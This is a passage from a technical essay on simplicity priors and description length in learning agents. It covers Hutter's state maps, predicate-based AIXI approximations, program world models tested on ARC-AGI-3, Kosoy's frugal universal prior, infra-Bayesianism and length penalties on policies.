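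Hutter points out that this differs from an ordinary two-part code. The agent never encodes its observations, so a camera image can be any size. The states are not data either, because the map creates them. Someone who only wanted to transmit the states and rewards would not need Φ, so the third term only expresses a preference for simple maps. Hutter says its main purpose is to help the agent generalise, not to save computation.

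To find a good map, the agent splits or merges states at random and keeps a change that shortens the code length. To avoid getting stuck, it also keeps some changes that increase the code length, with a probability that halves for each extra bit. Choosing a map does not make the agent explore, so Hutter adds to the agent's model an imaginary state with a very high reward, which any rarely tried action might reach.

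The first term of the cost can lead to a poor choice. Suppose the agent sees the roll of a die at every step, gets a reward of 1 if it then names the number, and has guessed at random for 1,000 steps. A map with one state for each number takes about 2,585 bits to encode the states, after which the rewards follow from the states and actions. A map with a single state takes only about 650 bits, all for the rewards. The map that ignores the die therefore has the lower cost, even without counting the bits for the frequencies, but an agent that uses it earns an average of 1/6 per step instead of 1.

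Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) raise this objection in general terms in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*. The code for the states does not depend on the rewards, so a short code is not evidence that the states are useful. They drop this code and minimise only the total length of the codes for the rewards and the map. In the die example, the agent then chooses the six states.

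### Predicates and outside knowledge

Yang-Zhao and colleagues combined Hutter's idea with context trees. In their agent, each node of the tree tests whether a statement about the whole history, called a predicate, is true, instead of testing one recent bit. A predicate can be "the infection rate rose since the last step" or "the number of steps so far is a multiple of seven". The fast average over all trees still works because it doesn't depend on what the nodes test.

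The main experiment was a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people and 5,451 contacts, taken from email data. At each step the agent could do nothing, quarantine the most central people, or vaccinate a fifth of the population. Quarantine reduced its reward by 1 per person and vaccination by 0.5. Each positive test also reduced the reward, and ending the epidemic added 2 per person. The agent saw only test results, and many people went untested.

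The team generated 1,489 predicates, of which 1,326 were about the agent's own past actions. Every subset of these predicates is a possible map, so there are about 10^448 possible maps. A preliminary step estimated which predicates helped predict rewards, including rare ones, and kept between 23 and 34. The context tree then averaged over ways of combining them.

When positive tests carried a large penalty and the vaccine was weak, the agent learned to quarantine almost continuously and ended the epidemic quickly. With a stronger vaccine, it mostly vaccinated and used quarantine occasionally. Two older methods that received the same 1,489 predicates did not improve with training. The agent's rewards also did not improve when a random forest, a standard selection method, chose 30 predicates for it. Selecting the predicates therefore mattered as much as averaging over the trees, and description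 length influenced the selection only indirectly.

The agent's behaviour was still far from optimal in most settings. It never learned that vaccinating a person more than twice has no further effect. Yang-Zhao and colleagues explain that no combination of their predicates could express this, so more data would not have helped. They expect that putting better knowledge into the original list of predicates would solve the problem.

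*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) provides a way to add such knowledge while the agent is running. An outside source, such as a human expert, suggests new information, which the agent turns into candidate models. The agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, has a performance guarantee relative to the best sequence of models available to it over time. In tests that again included epidemics, it adapted quickly when it received useful knowledge. The guarantee depends on what the expert supplies, so the expert now does part of the work of finding a good hypothesis.

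### World models written as programs

A language model can also suggest hypotheses. In recent systems, it writes a program that simulates the environment, and a planner runs the program to predict the effects of different actions. These systems can use a general-purpose programming language, which context trees do not allow, without trying every program in turn. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, notes that people can inspect and test such a program separately from the language model that wrote it.

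WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) builds a Python model from its own experience and revises the model when it contradicts a recorded transition. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system by Dainese and colleagues in which a language model edits the simulation and a search keeps the versions that best explain the data. Lehrach and colleagues (2025) translate the written rules of a game into a program that a tree search can use. According to the survey, writing, correcting and running these programs can take a lot of computation.

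These systems choose programs by accuracy rather than length. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) aims for the smallest program that matches the data, but its programs describe other agents. Work on modeling environments has used simplicity less formally.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested whether it helps on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes compared with first-time human players. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) had presented an agent that combined a program, prompts to simplify it and checks against past observations. Rodionov built four versions to separate the effects of these parts.

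1. The textual version describes the game in words. It can still write small programs when it needs them.
2. The executable version must also maintain a program that simulates the game.
3. The simplification version is regularly told to replace special cases in the program with general rules.
4. The verification version must also reproduce every recorded observation exactly, and receives templates and checking tools for this.

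Two language models, gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.5, ran all four versions at two levels of reasoning effort. Each combination played the same 25 public games once and carried nothing over between games.

The verification version scored highest in all four settings, sometimes by a small margin, but it used substantially more resources. Simplification raised the executable version's score in three settings and lowered it in the weakest. With gpt-5.5, the textual version did better than the executable one at both levels of effort. The differences between versions were often smaller than the gains from a better model or more reasoning.

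In a later run with the stronger gpt-5.6-sol, the verification version completed every level in fewer than half as many actions as people took. At the highest effort, the textual version also completed every level, with 41 per cent fewer actions than people. A capable enough model therefore did not need a permanent program to succeed on these games, though the verification version still scored higher and succeeded with less effort.

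This is modest evidence for Occam's razor, because each version played each game only once and no version had verification without simplification. Rodionov stresses that the prompts are a practical substitute for MDL, since nothing measures the length of the program or weighs it against errors.

The sample bound of Blumer and colleagues shows why some preference for simplicity is necessary here. A program that stores every recorded screen and plays it back passes the replay check perfectly. In Rodionov's setup, the agent could take at most 1,500 actions on a level. Even if these were independent examples, the bound would guarantee 95 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence only for rules of up to about 100 bits, or about 13 characters of plain-text Python.

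The language model may supply the missing preference. A program that the model would write once in a thousand attempts takes only about ten bits in the code defined by the model's probabilities, so a thousand characters of ordinary Python may have a much shorter description than their number suggests. Whether neural networks favour simple hypotheses in general is a separate question. Grünwald also requires that one choose the code before seeing the data, but the public games are older than gpt-5.6-sol and may have been in its training data. Rodionov therefore draws no conclusion from that run about unfamiliar games.

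### What each language cannot express

A context tree cannot count beyond its depth. For example, a short program can generate a sequence that repeats 999 zeros followed by a 1, but a tree must use the previous 999 bits to predict the 1, and describing that tree takes about 2,000 bits. A tree of depth 96 can only learn to give the 1 a probability of about 1 in 904 after 96 zeros. Veness and colleagues did not expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

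A map to states can remember something indefinitely if it computes the next state from the current state and the next observation. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) describes maps of this kind, in which a single state can record that a door was unlocked long ago. But a finite set of states cannot keep an unlimited count. In Hutter's basic version, states also have no internal structure, so a robot that tracks twenty yes-or-no features has about a million states, and what it learns in one does not carry over to the others.

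A single predicate can test for a long count or an old event, but only if someone includes that predicate in the list. The epidemic agent's error about repeated vaccination arose because its list lacked such a predicate.

Python programs can express all of these regularities, but exact replay is unsuitable for a noisy world. A program that correctly models a fair coin will fail to reproduce half of the recorded flips, so the check will reject it in favour of a list of the flips. The two-part code would accept the coin model, because each surprise only adds to the description length. Detailed images are also difficult, since a program that draws every pixel correctly could be enormous. *Code World Model* (2026) uses a program to track the state of the world and a neural network to turn that state into video.

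In practice, the difficulty of searching for programs limits their use as hypotheses. If a language model gives a program a probability of one in 10^12, the program takes only about 40 bits to encode using the model's probabilities. But an agent that samples a few hundred candidates from the model will almost certainly not generate that program, unless feedback from failed attempts guides the model towards it.

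## What a rich and tractable simplicity prior would need

Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a small research group on the mathematics of agents, wants a prior that combines the speed of context trees with much of the expressive power of programs. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she calls it a frugal universal prior and sets four conditions for it.

1. It gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.
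2. It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world.
3. An agent can feasibly find a near-optimal policy for each hypothesis. One way to make this exact is to require a computing time that is polynomial in the length of the history and of the hypothesis.
4. If there are no traps, a feasible algorithm can learn the true hypothesis with low regret.

Markov decision processes with few states meet only the conditions on planning and learning. An agent can plan backwards from its last step. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 100 steps, this takes about 400 million multiplications, which a laptop can do quickly. Learning is also feasible because the agent only has to estimate what follows each of the 4,000 combinations of state and action.

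But priors over such processes usually ignore description length. The table for a world where every room works the same way is as large as the table for a world where every room is different. The class is also poor, because the table needs entries for every joint state, and thirty objects with ten possible states each have 10^30 joint states.

### The password game

It seems reasonable to hope that an agent's regret depends on how much it has to learn. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved a result of this kind for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions in an unchanging environment. Their bound on regret grows with the square root of the prior's entropy. For larger environments without traps, one might hope for a bound that grows more slowly than time and is polynomial in the environment's description length and diameter, the number of steps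 an agent needs to get from any state to any other.

Kosoy's password game rules this out. The agent types bits into a terminal, and after n bits the terminal compares them with a secret password. If they match, the agent enters a state that gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays there. Otherwise, it has to start again. All other states give a reward of 0.

For n = 20 there are 1,048,576 possible passwords. An agent that tries them in random order needs about 524,000 attempts on average, each taking 20 steps, so it loses about 10.5 million in reward compared with an agent that knew the password. Yet describing the game takes only 20 bits for the password plus a fixed number for the rules, and the diameter is about 40 steps. Each extra bit in the password adds one bit to the description and about two steps to the diameter, but doubles the number of passwords.

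When an agent guessing a password learns only whether each guess was right, a wrong guess rules out one candidate and reduces the agent's uncertainty by little more than a millionth of a bit. If the prior gives the true password a weight of w = 2^(−n), the agent's regret grows with 1/w, whereas the errors of a predictor that sees every correct answer grow with log(1/w).

Kosoy attributes this to the usual definition of a guarantee rather than to the agent. However clever an agent is, it can't match one that already knows the password. A useful bound therefore has to treat hidden passwords separately from regularities that an agent can discover piece by piece. Description length alone isn't enough to tell them apart, since both may take 20 bits to describe.

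### Planning when mistakes are permanent

According to Kosoy, traps make approximating the Bayes-optimal policy NP-hard, even when the agent has only a few hypotheses and each is deterministic with a small number of states. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

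A puzzle with switches shows where the difficulty comes from. An agent walks past 100 switches, sets each one up or down, and can never go back. It has 400 equally likely hypotheses, each specifying positions for three of the switches. If a hypothesis is true, a door opens as soon as the agent sets any one of its three switches to the specified position, and the room behind the door gives a reward of 1 forever. If the agent reaches the end without opening the door, it stays in a room with no reward.

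Each hypothesis needs only 102 states and about 24 bits beyond the rules they all share. Until the door opens, the agent learns only that it is still closed, so a policy amounts to a list of 100 switch positions. The best list satisfies the most hypotheses. Finding it among about 10^30 possible lists is a standard NP-hard problem called maximum satisfiability. Random positions satisfy seven-eighths of the hypotheses on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a fixed improvement on that fraction, unless all problems with easily checked solutions are easy to solve.

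The puzzle would be trivial if the agent could return to the start, because it could then test one hypothesis per walk and succeed after at most 400 walks. Because it cannot return, it must find a single plan that works for as many hypotheses as possible. A different description language would help only if it excluded these hypotheses or made them improbable, even though they are all very simple.

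Kosoy suggests looking for the best approximation that an efficient planner can guarantee. She also proposes that the agent start with actions it already knows are safe. Exploring these may reveal more safe actions, which may reveal others. She would then compare the agent's performance only with policies that use safe actions it could have discovered this way.

### Languages built from parts

Even a single hypothesis without traps can be hard to plan with. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* proves that some Markov decision processes with short descriptions have policies that no description of polynomial length can express, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Feng and Zhong's *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* also finds that a model can be easier to represent than its optimal policy. The prior's language for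 describing worlds must therefore make planning easier as well as keep descriptions short.

Kosoy argues that arbitrary limits on programs, such as those in AIXItl, work badly because they have nothing to do with how a program's parts fit together. She proposes languages that build large environments from small ones. One of them, compositional polytope MDPs, has two operations, one of which combines parts that do not interact and change at separate times. The agent can plan for each part separately, so thirty objects with ten states each become thirty small problems.

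The second operation joins a fast process to a slow one. The slow process changes rarely, and how it changes depends on how often the agent took each action in each state of the fast process. A shopkeeper's reputation, for instance, might depend on how often customers found the shop open last year, and not on the order of the days. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, so the planner can search that instead of every sequence of days. Opening the shop on a quiet morning may earn nothing that day but improve the shopkeeper's reputation, and Kosoy sees this as a natural way to define instrumental value.

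Under some assumptions about the rewards, the agent can compute an optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description, even if the environment has exponentially many states. The 2023 agenda lists regret bounds for this language as future work. The language also cannot describe two parts that affect each other on the same time scale, such as two players in a fast game.

String machines are more expressive. They are networks of transducers, machines with a finite number of states that turn one structure into another, and a transducer's output can itself be a machine. *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (Cataltepe and Kosoy, 2024) starts from the problem that ordinary automata can be enormous even when their descriptions are short. For example, eight counters that repeat after 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 steps have 77 states between them, but a single automaton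 that tracks all eight needs 9,699,690.

Without restrictions, string machines can reproduce any program, so they have the same problems as programs. Cataltepe and Kosoy give each component a degree that measures its size, and the degrees add up when components are combined. They prove that deterministic string machines run in polynomial time under certain conditions. Hypotheses that meet these conditions are feasible to run, but the paper gives no algorithm for learning them or planning with them.

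### Predicting sequences that repeat themselves

Research on learning has progressed further in the simpler case of prediction without actions. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest straight-line program that produces it. Such a program is a list of rules that each define a new word by joining two earlier ones. It has no loops or conditions, but each rule can double a word's length.

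One of her examples is the Thue-Morse sequence, which starts with 0 and repeatedly appends a copy of itself with every bit flipped: 0, 01, 0110, 01101001. Each step needs one rule for the new word and one for its flipped copy, so the first 2^20 bits (about a million) take only 39 rules. The sequence never becomes periodic, and no fixed number of recent bits is enough to predict it. For the earlier example of 999 zeros followed by a 1, a straight-line program needs 17 rules for one block and one more each time the number of blocks doubles, while a context tree needs about 2,000 bits.

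A counting argument explains why short programs of this kind are learnable. In a program of 40 rules, each rule picks two words from at most 41, so there are fewer than 2^430 such programs. A predictor can guess each bit by majority vote among the programs that fit the past bits. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining programs, so the predictor makes fewer than 430 mistakes, even on a million bits. Kosoy proves more generally that, for any measure of complexity, mistakes can stay proportional to complexity, up to logarithmic factors, if and only if the logarithm of the number of sequences of complexity at most m grows no faster than roughly m.

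No computer could carry out that vote, but Kosoy found an efficient algorithm that makes O(m log n) mistakes on a sequence of n symbols whose shortest straight-line program has size m. It uses LZ77, a compression method that replaces a repeated passage with a pointer to an earlier copy. The algorithm's memory use also grows only as m log n. For highly repetitive sequences, the total running time is therefore nearly proportional to n.

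As far as Kosoy knows, nobody had used LZ77 for prediction before. Earlier predictors used a related method, LZ78, which cannot compress a sequence of n symbols to much less than √n, however regular the sequence is. LZ77 can reduce some sequences to a length proportional to log n.

This is the clearest progress so far towards a simplicity measure that is both useful and tractable, but the class is still narrow. If one bit in a hundred of the Thue-Morse sequence flips at random, a million bits contain about 10,000 errors. Each error can add around twenty rules to the program, which makes the bound on mistakes useless. The digits of π and the output of a pseudorandom generator have short ordinary programs but, as far as anyone knows, no short straight-line programs. The algorithm can avoid the cryptographic barrier because the class leaves out such generators.

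In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy calls the wider search compositional learning theory, and hopes it will either explain why deep learning generalises or lead to competitive alternatives. The table compares the candidates so far.

| Language | Favours short descriptions | What it describes | Planning | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Markov decision processes | No | Worlds with few states | Polynomial time | Polynomial time without traps |
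| Compositional polytope MDPs | Possible | Separate parts and time scales | Polynomial time for suitable rewards | Regret bounds open in 2023 |
| String machines | Possible | Adjustable, up to all programs | Open | Open |
| Straight-line programs | Yes | Repetitive sequences without noise | Does not apply | Few mistakes, little computation |

### Hypotheses that leave things out

A tractable prior can hardly contain a complete description of the real world. Kosoy argues that an agent can usually learn a hypothesis only if it can also find a good policy for it, which usually requires being able to simulate the hypothesis. A world that contains other agents as powerful as the agent itself is too complex for it to simulate. The true environment is then missing from the prior, and the guarantees for realizable problems no longer apply.

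Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, uses hypotheses that only partly describe the world. Each hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions, or a generalisation of such a set, without specifying which distribution is correct. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set. Kosoy compares this to a game against an opponent called Murphy, who picks the distribution.

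Suppose a left lever always gives a reward of 0.5, and a right lever gives 0 or 1 by a mechanism too complex to model. A partial hypothesis might be only that the right lever gives 1 with a probability of at least 0.6 at every step, whatever happened before. The right lever's worst-case expected reward is then 0.6 per step, so the agent pulls it. If the hypothesis is true, the agent can learn to earn an average of about 0.6 or more per step without predicting individual rewards. An agent with a full model could do better by pulling left whenever the right lever was about to give 0.

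Partial hypotheses therefore suit a frugal prior, because a short statement about a complicated world can be true and easy to plan with. The method's update rule is also dynamically consistent, so a plan that was best at the start remains best as observations arrive. Kosoy has since published results on infra-Bayesian linear bandits (2024) and a general theory of regret for infra-Bayesian learning (2025), both of which concern how much an agent must observe. The 2023 agenda leaves open how much computing time the bandit problems need, and it doesn't offer a rich language of partial hypotheses in which planning is fast.

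A more conventional approach compares the agent with the best hypothesis it has. The regret bound then includes a term proportional to both time and the distance between the truth and the nearest hypothesis. This is reasonable if some hypothesis is nearly right. If every hypothesis is badly wrong about something irrelevant to reward, the distance can be large and the bound weak. A partial hypothesis could avoid this problem by leaving the irrelevant part out.

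### Whether neural networks already have such a prior

Kosoy considers it plausible that deep learning algorithms, such as those that train transformers, already learn with a frugal universal prior. These algorithms handle rich data in feasible time, and there is some evidence that they are biased towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in a position paper that Sterkenburg cites, report that language models are more likely to generate low-complexity sequences, even when their weights are random. This is a fairly weak test, because a bias towards repetition over noise is compatible with many rankings of the longer hypotheses that matter in science or planning.

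One can also train a neural network to imitate Solomonoff's mixture. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein, Hutter and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of network on the outputs of random programs. To minimise its average log loss, a predictor has to match the distribution that produced the data. If random programs for a universal machine produce the data, that distribution is M, apart from limits on the programs' length and running time. Larger networks predicted better, and some of what the networks learned carried over to other kinds of sequence.

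The experiment shows that networks can learn a useful part of such a mixture when trained on suitable data, but not that a network trained on ordinary text has the same prior. A network can also score well on average while failing on difficult programs. A particular 1,000-bit pseudorandom generator is drawn with a probability of about 2^(−1,000), so a network could fail on it completely with no visible effect on its training loss. But M would make at most about 1,000 wrong guesses on the generator's output.

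Two recent papers disagree about whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) argue that they do. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that they compress statistical regularities, lose information, and need to be combined with methods that construct symbolic models.

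The disagreement depends partly on what counts as an approximation. As Sterkenburg pointed out, every computable predictor approximates M for some choice of machine and some limit on computation, so we can't predict how a model will behave just from knowing that it approximates M. Whole systems also differ less from symbolic methods than networks alone do, since the agents in Rodionov's experiments used a language model to write and test programs.

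A fairer standard would allow for the predictor's limited computing time. One way to do this is to restrict the two-part code to programs that run within a fixed time limit. The length of the best program then measures the structure that a bounded observer can find, and the rest counts as noise. For a million bits from a secure pseudorandom generator with a 1,000-bit description, an efficient observer finds almost no structure and about a million bits of noise. By this standard, a network that treats the bits as random makes no mistake. But the standard describes what an ideal observer could find within the time limit, and does not show that training would find it.

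### Two notions of simplicity

Besides description length, researchers apply a notion of simplicity from singular learning theory to neural networks. This theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies models in which different parameter settings give the same predictions. It measures simplicity by the learning coefficient λ, which depends on how much of the parameter space fits the data almost as well as the best setting. In an ordinary model without redundant parameters, λ is half the number of parameters.

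A model that depends only on the product of two parameters, for example, effectively has only one number to learn, so its λ is 1/2, compared with 1 for an ordinary two-parameter model. Averaging over the parameters instead of knowing the best ones adds about λ log₂ n bits to the code length for n data points. For a million data points, that is about 10 bits for the first model and 20 for the second, apart from smaller terms. The mixture over context trees similarly needs about ½ log₂ n extra bits for each leaf it has to estimate.

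Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, relate the two notions by constructing a single program that behaves like a Bayesian learner. The program picks a region of parameter space at random according to the prior, generates a data point from the centre of the region, and narrows the region as it goes on. Rounding to the centre changes the log probability by at most 1/t² at step t. These errors add up to at most π²/6 over an infinite run, so the probability the program gives any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability given by exact Bayesian averaging.

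This program is one of those in Solomonoff's mixture, which gives an upper bound on the code length of the data under M. Apart from a smaller term in log log n, the bound is

−log M(data) ≤ nL + λ log n + constant,

where L is the average loss at the best parameter setting. The length of the model's description affects only the constant. The learning coefficient determines how the cost grows with the amount of data.

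A model can therefore be simple in one sense and complex in the other. Suppose 200 bits describe a model with 1,000 parameters, none redundant. Its λ is 500, so learning the parameters from a million data points takes about 10,000 bits, fifty times the length of the description. A large network with a short description may have a much smaller λ than its number of parameters suggests, if many parameter settings give the same predictions.

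The result is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that trained networks approximate M. Some other program may explain the same data with far fewer bits. The result also assumes independent data from a fixed distribution and an exact average over parameters, while training a real network ends at a single parameter setting. Vaintrob doubts that we can learn much about realistic models from theorems about this kind of averaging, but concedes that methods often work in practice even when the theory allows for extremely slow convergence. The result doesn't yet help with planning, because an agent can learn a model with a small λ and still be unable to find a good policy for it.

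### Guarantees without a simplicity prior

Some theories of bounded reasoning do not favor short hypotheses. One is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016 to handle uncertainty about mathematics. M assigns no uncertainty to the consequences of a program, because its definition assumes unlimited time to run the program. A real reasoner may be unsure about a distant digit of π even though a short program determines it.

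A logical inductor sets the probabilities of mathematical statements like prices in a market. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and efficient trading programs buy and sell these shares. The prices must not allow any trader to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose every program in some series outputs 0, but proving this takes longer for each successive program. A trader that detects the pattern can buy shares in "the next program outputs 0" whenever they are cheap. If they stayed cheap, its profits would grow without limit, so the prices have to rise towards 1, often long before the proofs are found.

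The algorithm has to list the traders in some order and give them starting budgets, which can be larger for shorter programs. But the guarantee holds for any order and any positive budgets with a finite total. Like the dominance argument for M, the guarantee depends on including every efficient strategy. The order affects how long the prices take to become sensible.

Kosoy has four objections to logical induction as a theory of agents:

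- It concerns only beliefs, while an agent needs guarantees about achieving its goals.
- Its guarantees hold in the limit and give no useful rate of convergence. It learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, which she expects to be astronomically inefficient, because an agent should choose which computations to run.
- It isn't designed to be computationally feasible.
- It doesn't use what it has learned to improve how it learns.

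Kosoy's alternative is a metacognitive agent, which can run programs of its choice and learn from their outputs. Running a program rarely does permanent harm, so the agent can explore computations more freely than it can explore the outside world. Suppose a short, slow program describes its environment and a long, fast one gives the same predictions. The agent can learn the short program from a few observations, use spare computing time to discover that the two agree, and then act using the fast one. This would combine the short program's statistical advantage with the long program's speed. Kosoy presents this as a research direction, and no algorithm yet has the guarantees she wants.

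*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that makes decisions using an idea similar to the market. The agent faces a series of choices, and each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent itself expects, and may reject it only if its promises turn out to be false. One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction in which hypotheses bid for control with a limited budget. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money.

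Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed payment of 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 if some distant digit of π is even. If no efficient hypothesis can predict these digits and half of them are even, the agent learns to value the bet at 0.5 and takes it. It would refuse the bet if the guaranteed payment were 0.6. AIXI would know the digits after learning the short program for π.

These agents therefore meet Kosoy's demand for guarantees about reward, and they don't need to have the true environment among their hypotheses. But their guarantees are also about the long run, and an agent may take an extremely long time to first test an efficient hypothesis. The agents also rely on choices that recur. If a hypothesis recommends jumping off a cliff and predicts a high reward, the agent has to test it and won't survive to use the result.

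## Simplicity in policies instead of world models

The priors discussed so far rank hypotheses about the world, and the agent works out a policy afterwards. An agent could instead search for a good policy directly and prefer a short one, but this preference needs its own justification. The usual argument for short hypotheses relies on short codewords being scarce, because probabilities must sum to 1. Expected rewards don't have to sum to a fixed total. If the player in the coin game finds out that counting heads earns more than expected, "always guess one" does not earn any less. An agent that maximises expected reward is also indifferent between an elegant rule and a huge table that lists the same actions.

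### From short hypotheses to short policies

One approach tries to derive simplicity in policies from Occam's razor for hypotheses. Suppose a hypothesis about an environment takes 100 bits to describe. The instruction "follow the best policy for this environment" takes a fixed number of bits c, so the best policy can be described in at most 100 + c bits. An agent that uses Thompson sampling with a simplicity prior therefore tends to follow policies with short descriptions.

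This makes short policies a by-product of short hypotheses, but gives no reason to prefer short policies. The 100 + c bits also include a planner that might take longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. Replacing the planner with a fast heuristic adds only the heuristic's length, but may produce a worse policy.

A policy can also be part of a hypothesis. For example, the policy "always guess one" can be paired with the claim that it earns at least 0.5 per round on average. The pair is a partial hypothesis, like those of infra-Bayesianism, because it is either true or false but leaves out everything else about the coins. An agent can give such pairs prior probabilities that fall with their length, so the ordinary razor applies to them. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train such a pair, consisting of a policy and an estimate of the reward it will collect. But the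 length penalty then expresses doubt about the claim, so once the agent has confirmed the claim, a long policy is as good as a short one that earns the same.

Another approach treats choosing a policy as inference. The agent gives each policy a prior weight of 2^(−l), where l is the length of the policy's codeword in bits, and conditions on its own success. The weights sum to at most 1, so few policies can have short codewords. But suppose a 10-bit policy succeeds half the time and a 13-bit policy always succeeds. After conditioning on one success, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the 10-bit policy. They are even after three successes and favour the 13-bit policy only from the fourth. An agent that knows both success rates should choose the 13-bit policy, so the preference for short policies comes from the prior and still needs a justification.

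A more practical defence is that short policies are the only ones a search can find. There are 2^l strings of l bits and slightly fewer than 2^l shorter ones, so trying the shorter ones first at most doubles the work of an exhaustive search. An agent therefore loses little by looking for a short solution first, even if none exists. This justifies searching in order of length, but it gives no reason to keep a short policy when a better long one is available, such as one supplied by a teacher.

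### Noisy estimates of value

The strongest argument for preferring simple policies applies to agents that have to estimate a policy's value from experience. Suppose every policy has a true average reward of 0.5, and an agent tests each one in 1,000 episodes with a reward of either 0 or 1. The best of a thousand such policies will appear to average about 0.55, and the best of a million about 0.58. The excess over 0.5 is luck, and it grows with the number of policies the agent compares.

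A counting argument like the one for the Occam sample bound turns this into a penalty on length. Let each policy have a codeword of l bits in a prefix-free code that the agent fixed in advance. The agent estimates each policy's value by averaging its returns, which lie between 0 and 1, over n independent episodes.

1. For a single policy, the probability that the estimate exceeds the true value by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages.
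2. Allow each policy a failure probability of δ × 2^(−l). By the Kraft inequality, these add up to at most δ over all policies.
3. Set e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × 2^(−l) and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy then satisfies

true value ≥ estimated value − √((l ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The table gives the penalty for δ = 0.05.

| Length of policy | 1,000 episodes | 100,000 episodes |
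|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 50 bits | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 200 bits | 0.27 | 0.027 |

An agent that wants the best guaranteed value should therefore choose a 200-bit policy over a 10-bit one only if the longer policy's estimated value is higher by about 0.20 after 1,000 episodes, or about 0.02 after 100,000. The length penalty compensates for uncertainty, so it shrinks as evidence accumulates.

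The reason to prefer short policies also disappears if the agent calculates values exactly. AIXI's planner computes each policy's expected reward under the mixture without sampling, so it has no estimation error to correct. AIXI may be wrong about the world, but its prior over environments already accounts for that uncertainty.

Length also stops mattering if the agent tests each policy in new episodes. It can then allow the k-th policy it tests a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)), and these probabilities add up to δ. With 1,000 episodes per policy, the penalty is 0.04 for the first policy and 0.09 for the thousandth, even if each takes a million bits to describe. The penalty on length is useful when the agent searches many policies using the same episodes, such as when a simulator replays the same 1,000 sequences of random events for every policy.

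The bound gives no useful guarantee for an agent with only one life. With n = 1 and δ = 0.05, the penalty exceeds 1 for every policy, so the guaranteed value is below zero. A trap can put an agent in this position by preventing it from repeating the episode. An opponent who adapts to the agent's policy causes a different problem, because returns from past episodes no longer predict the policy's future return.

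### A price for information

Short policies may also take fewer resources to find and use. The difficulty of scaling AIXI down motivated Ortega's *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (2010). Approximations worked only in narrow domains or on toy problems, while spiders build webs and bees find food with very limited resources. Ortega set out to develop a theory of bounded choice that includes perfect rationality as a limiting case.

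From three axioms, Ortega derives a conversion rate between utility and information. In a simple version of the resulting rule, the agent starts with a default distribution p over its options and moves to a new distribution q. It chooses q to maximise

expected utility − (1/β) × relative entropy of q from p.

Relative entropy measures the information needed to move from one distribution to the other. A larger β means a smaller penalty on that information. The best q multiplies each option's default weight by e^(βU), where U is the option's utility, and then rescales the results so they sum to 1. The agent keeps its default distribution when β is 0 and chooses the option with the highest utility as β approaches infinity.

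If the options are policies with default weights 2^(−l), where l is length in bits, each extra bit halves a policy's weight, and an extra utility of ln 2/β doubles it. At β = 10, a policy therefore needs about 0.07 more utility to offset each extra bit, and one that is 20 bits longer needs 1.39 more to be as likely as the shorter one. That is impossible if utilities lie between 0 and 1. At β = 100, the longer policy needs only 0.14 more.

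The penalty on information doesn't shrink with experience. It still applies to an agent that knows every policy's value exactly, so the two arguments lead to different behaviour in the long run. The statistical penalty also grows only with the square root of the policy's description length, while the information penalty grows in proportion to that length.

Whether relative entropy is the right penalty for a policy depends on how the agent finds its policies. If it draws them at random from its default distribution, it needs about 1,000 draws on average to find a particular 10-bit policy and about a million to find a 20-bit one. If each draw reduces utility by a millionth of a unit, the search loses 0.001 units for the 10-bit policy and about 1 for the 20-bit one. This loss doubles with each extra bit, whereas relative entropy rises by a fixed amount. The formula also ignores running time,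 so a short policy gets a small penalty even if it takes years to choose an action. And because the formula works with any default distribution, it favours short policies only if that distribution already does.

### Compressing behaviour across tasks

In *Minimum Description Length Control*, Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2022) applied the two-part code to agents that learn several tasks. The data to compress are the actions that good policies take in those tasks. The agent has two policies, both neural networks. The control policy chooses the actions, and the default policy summarises what has worked across tasks. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, write the quantity to maximise as

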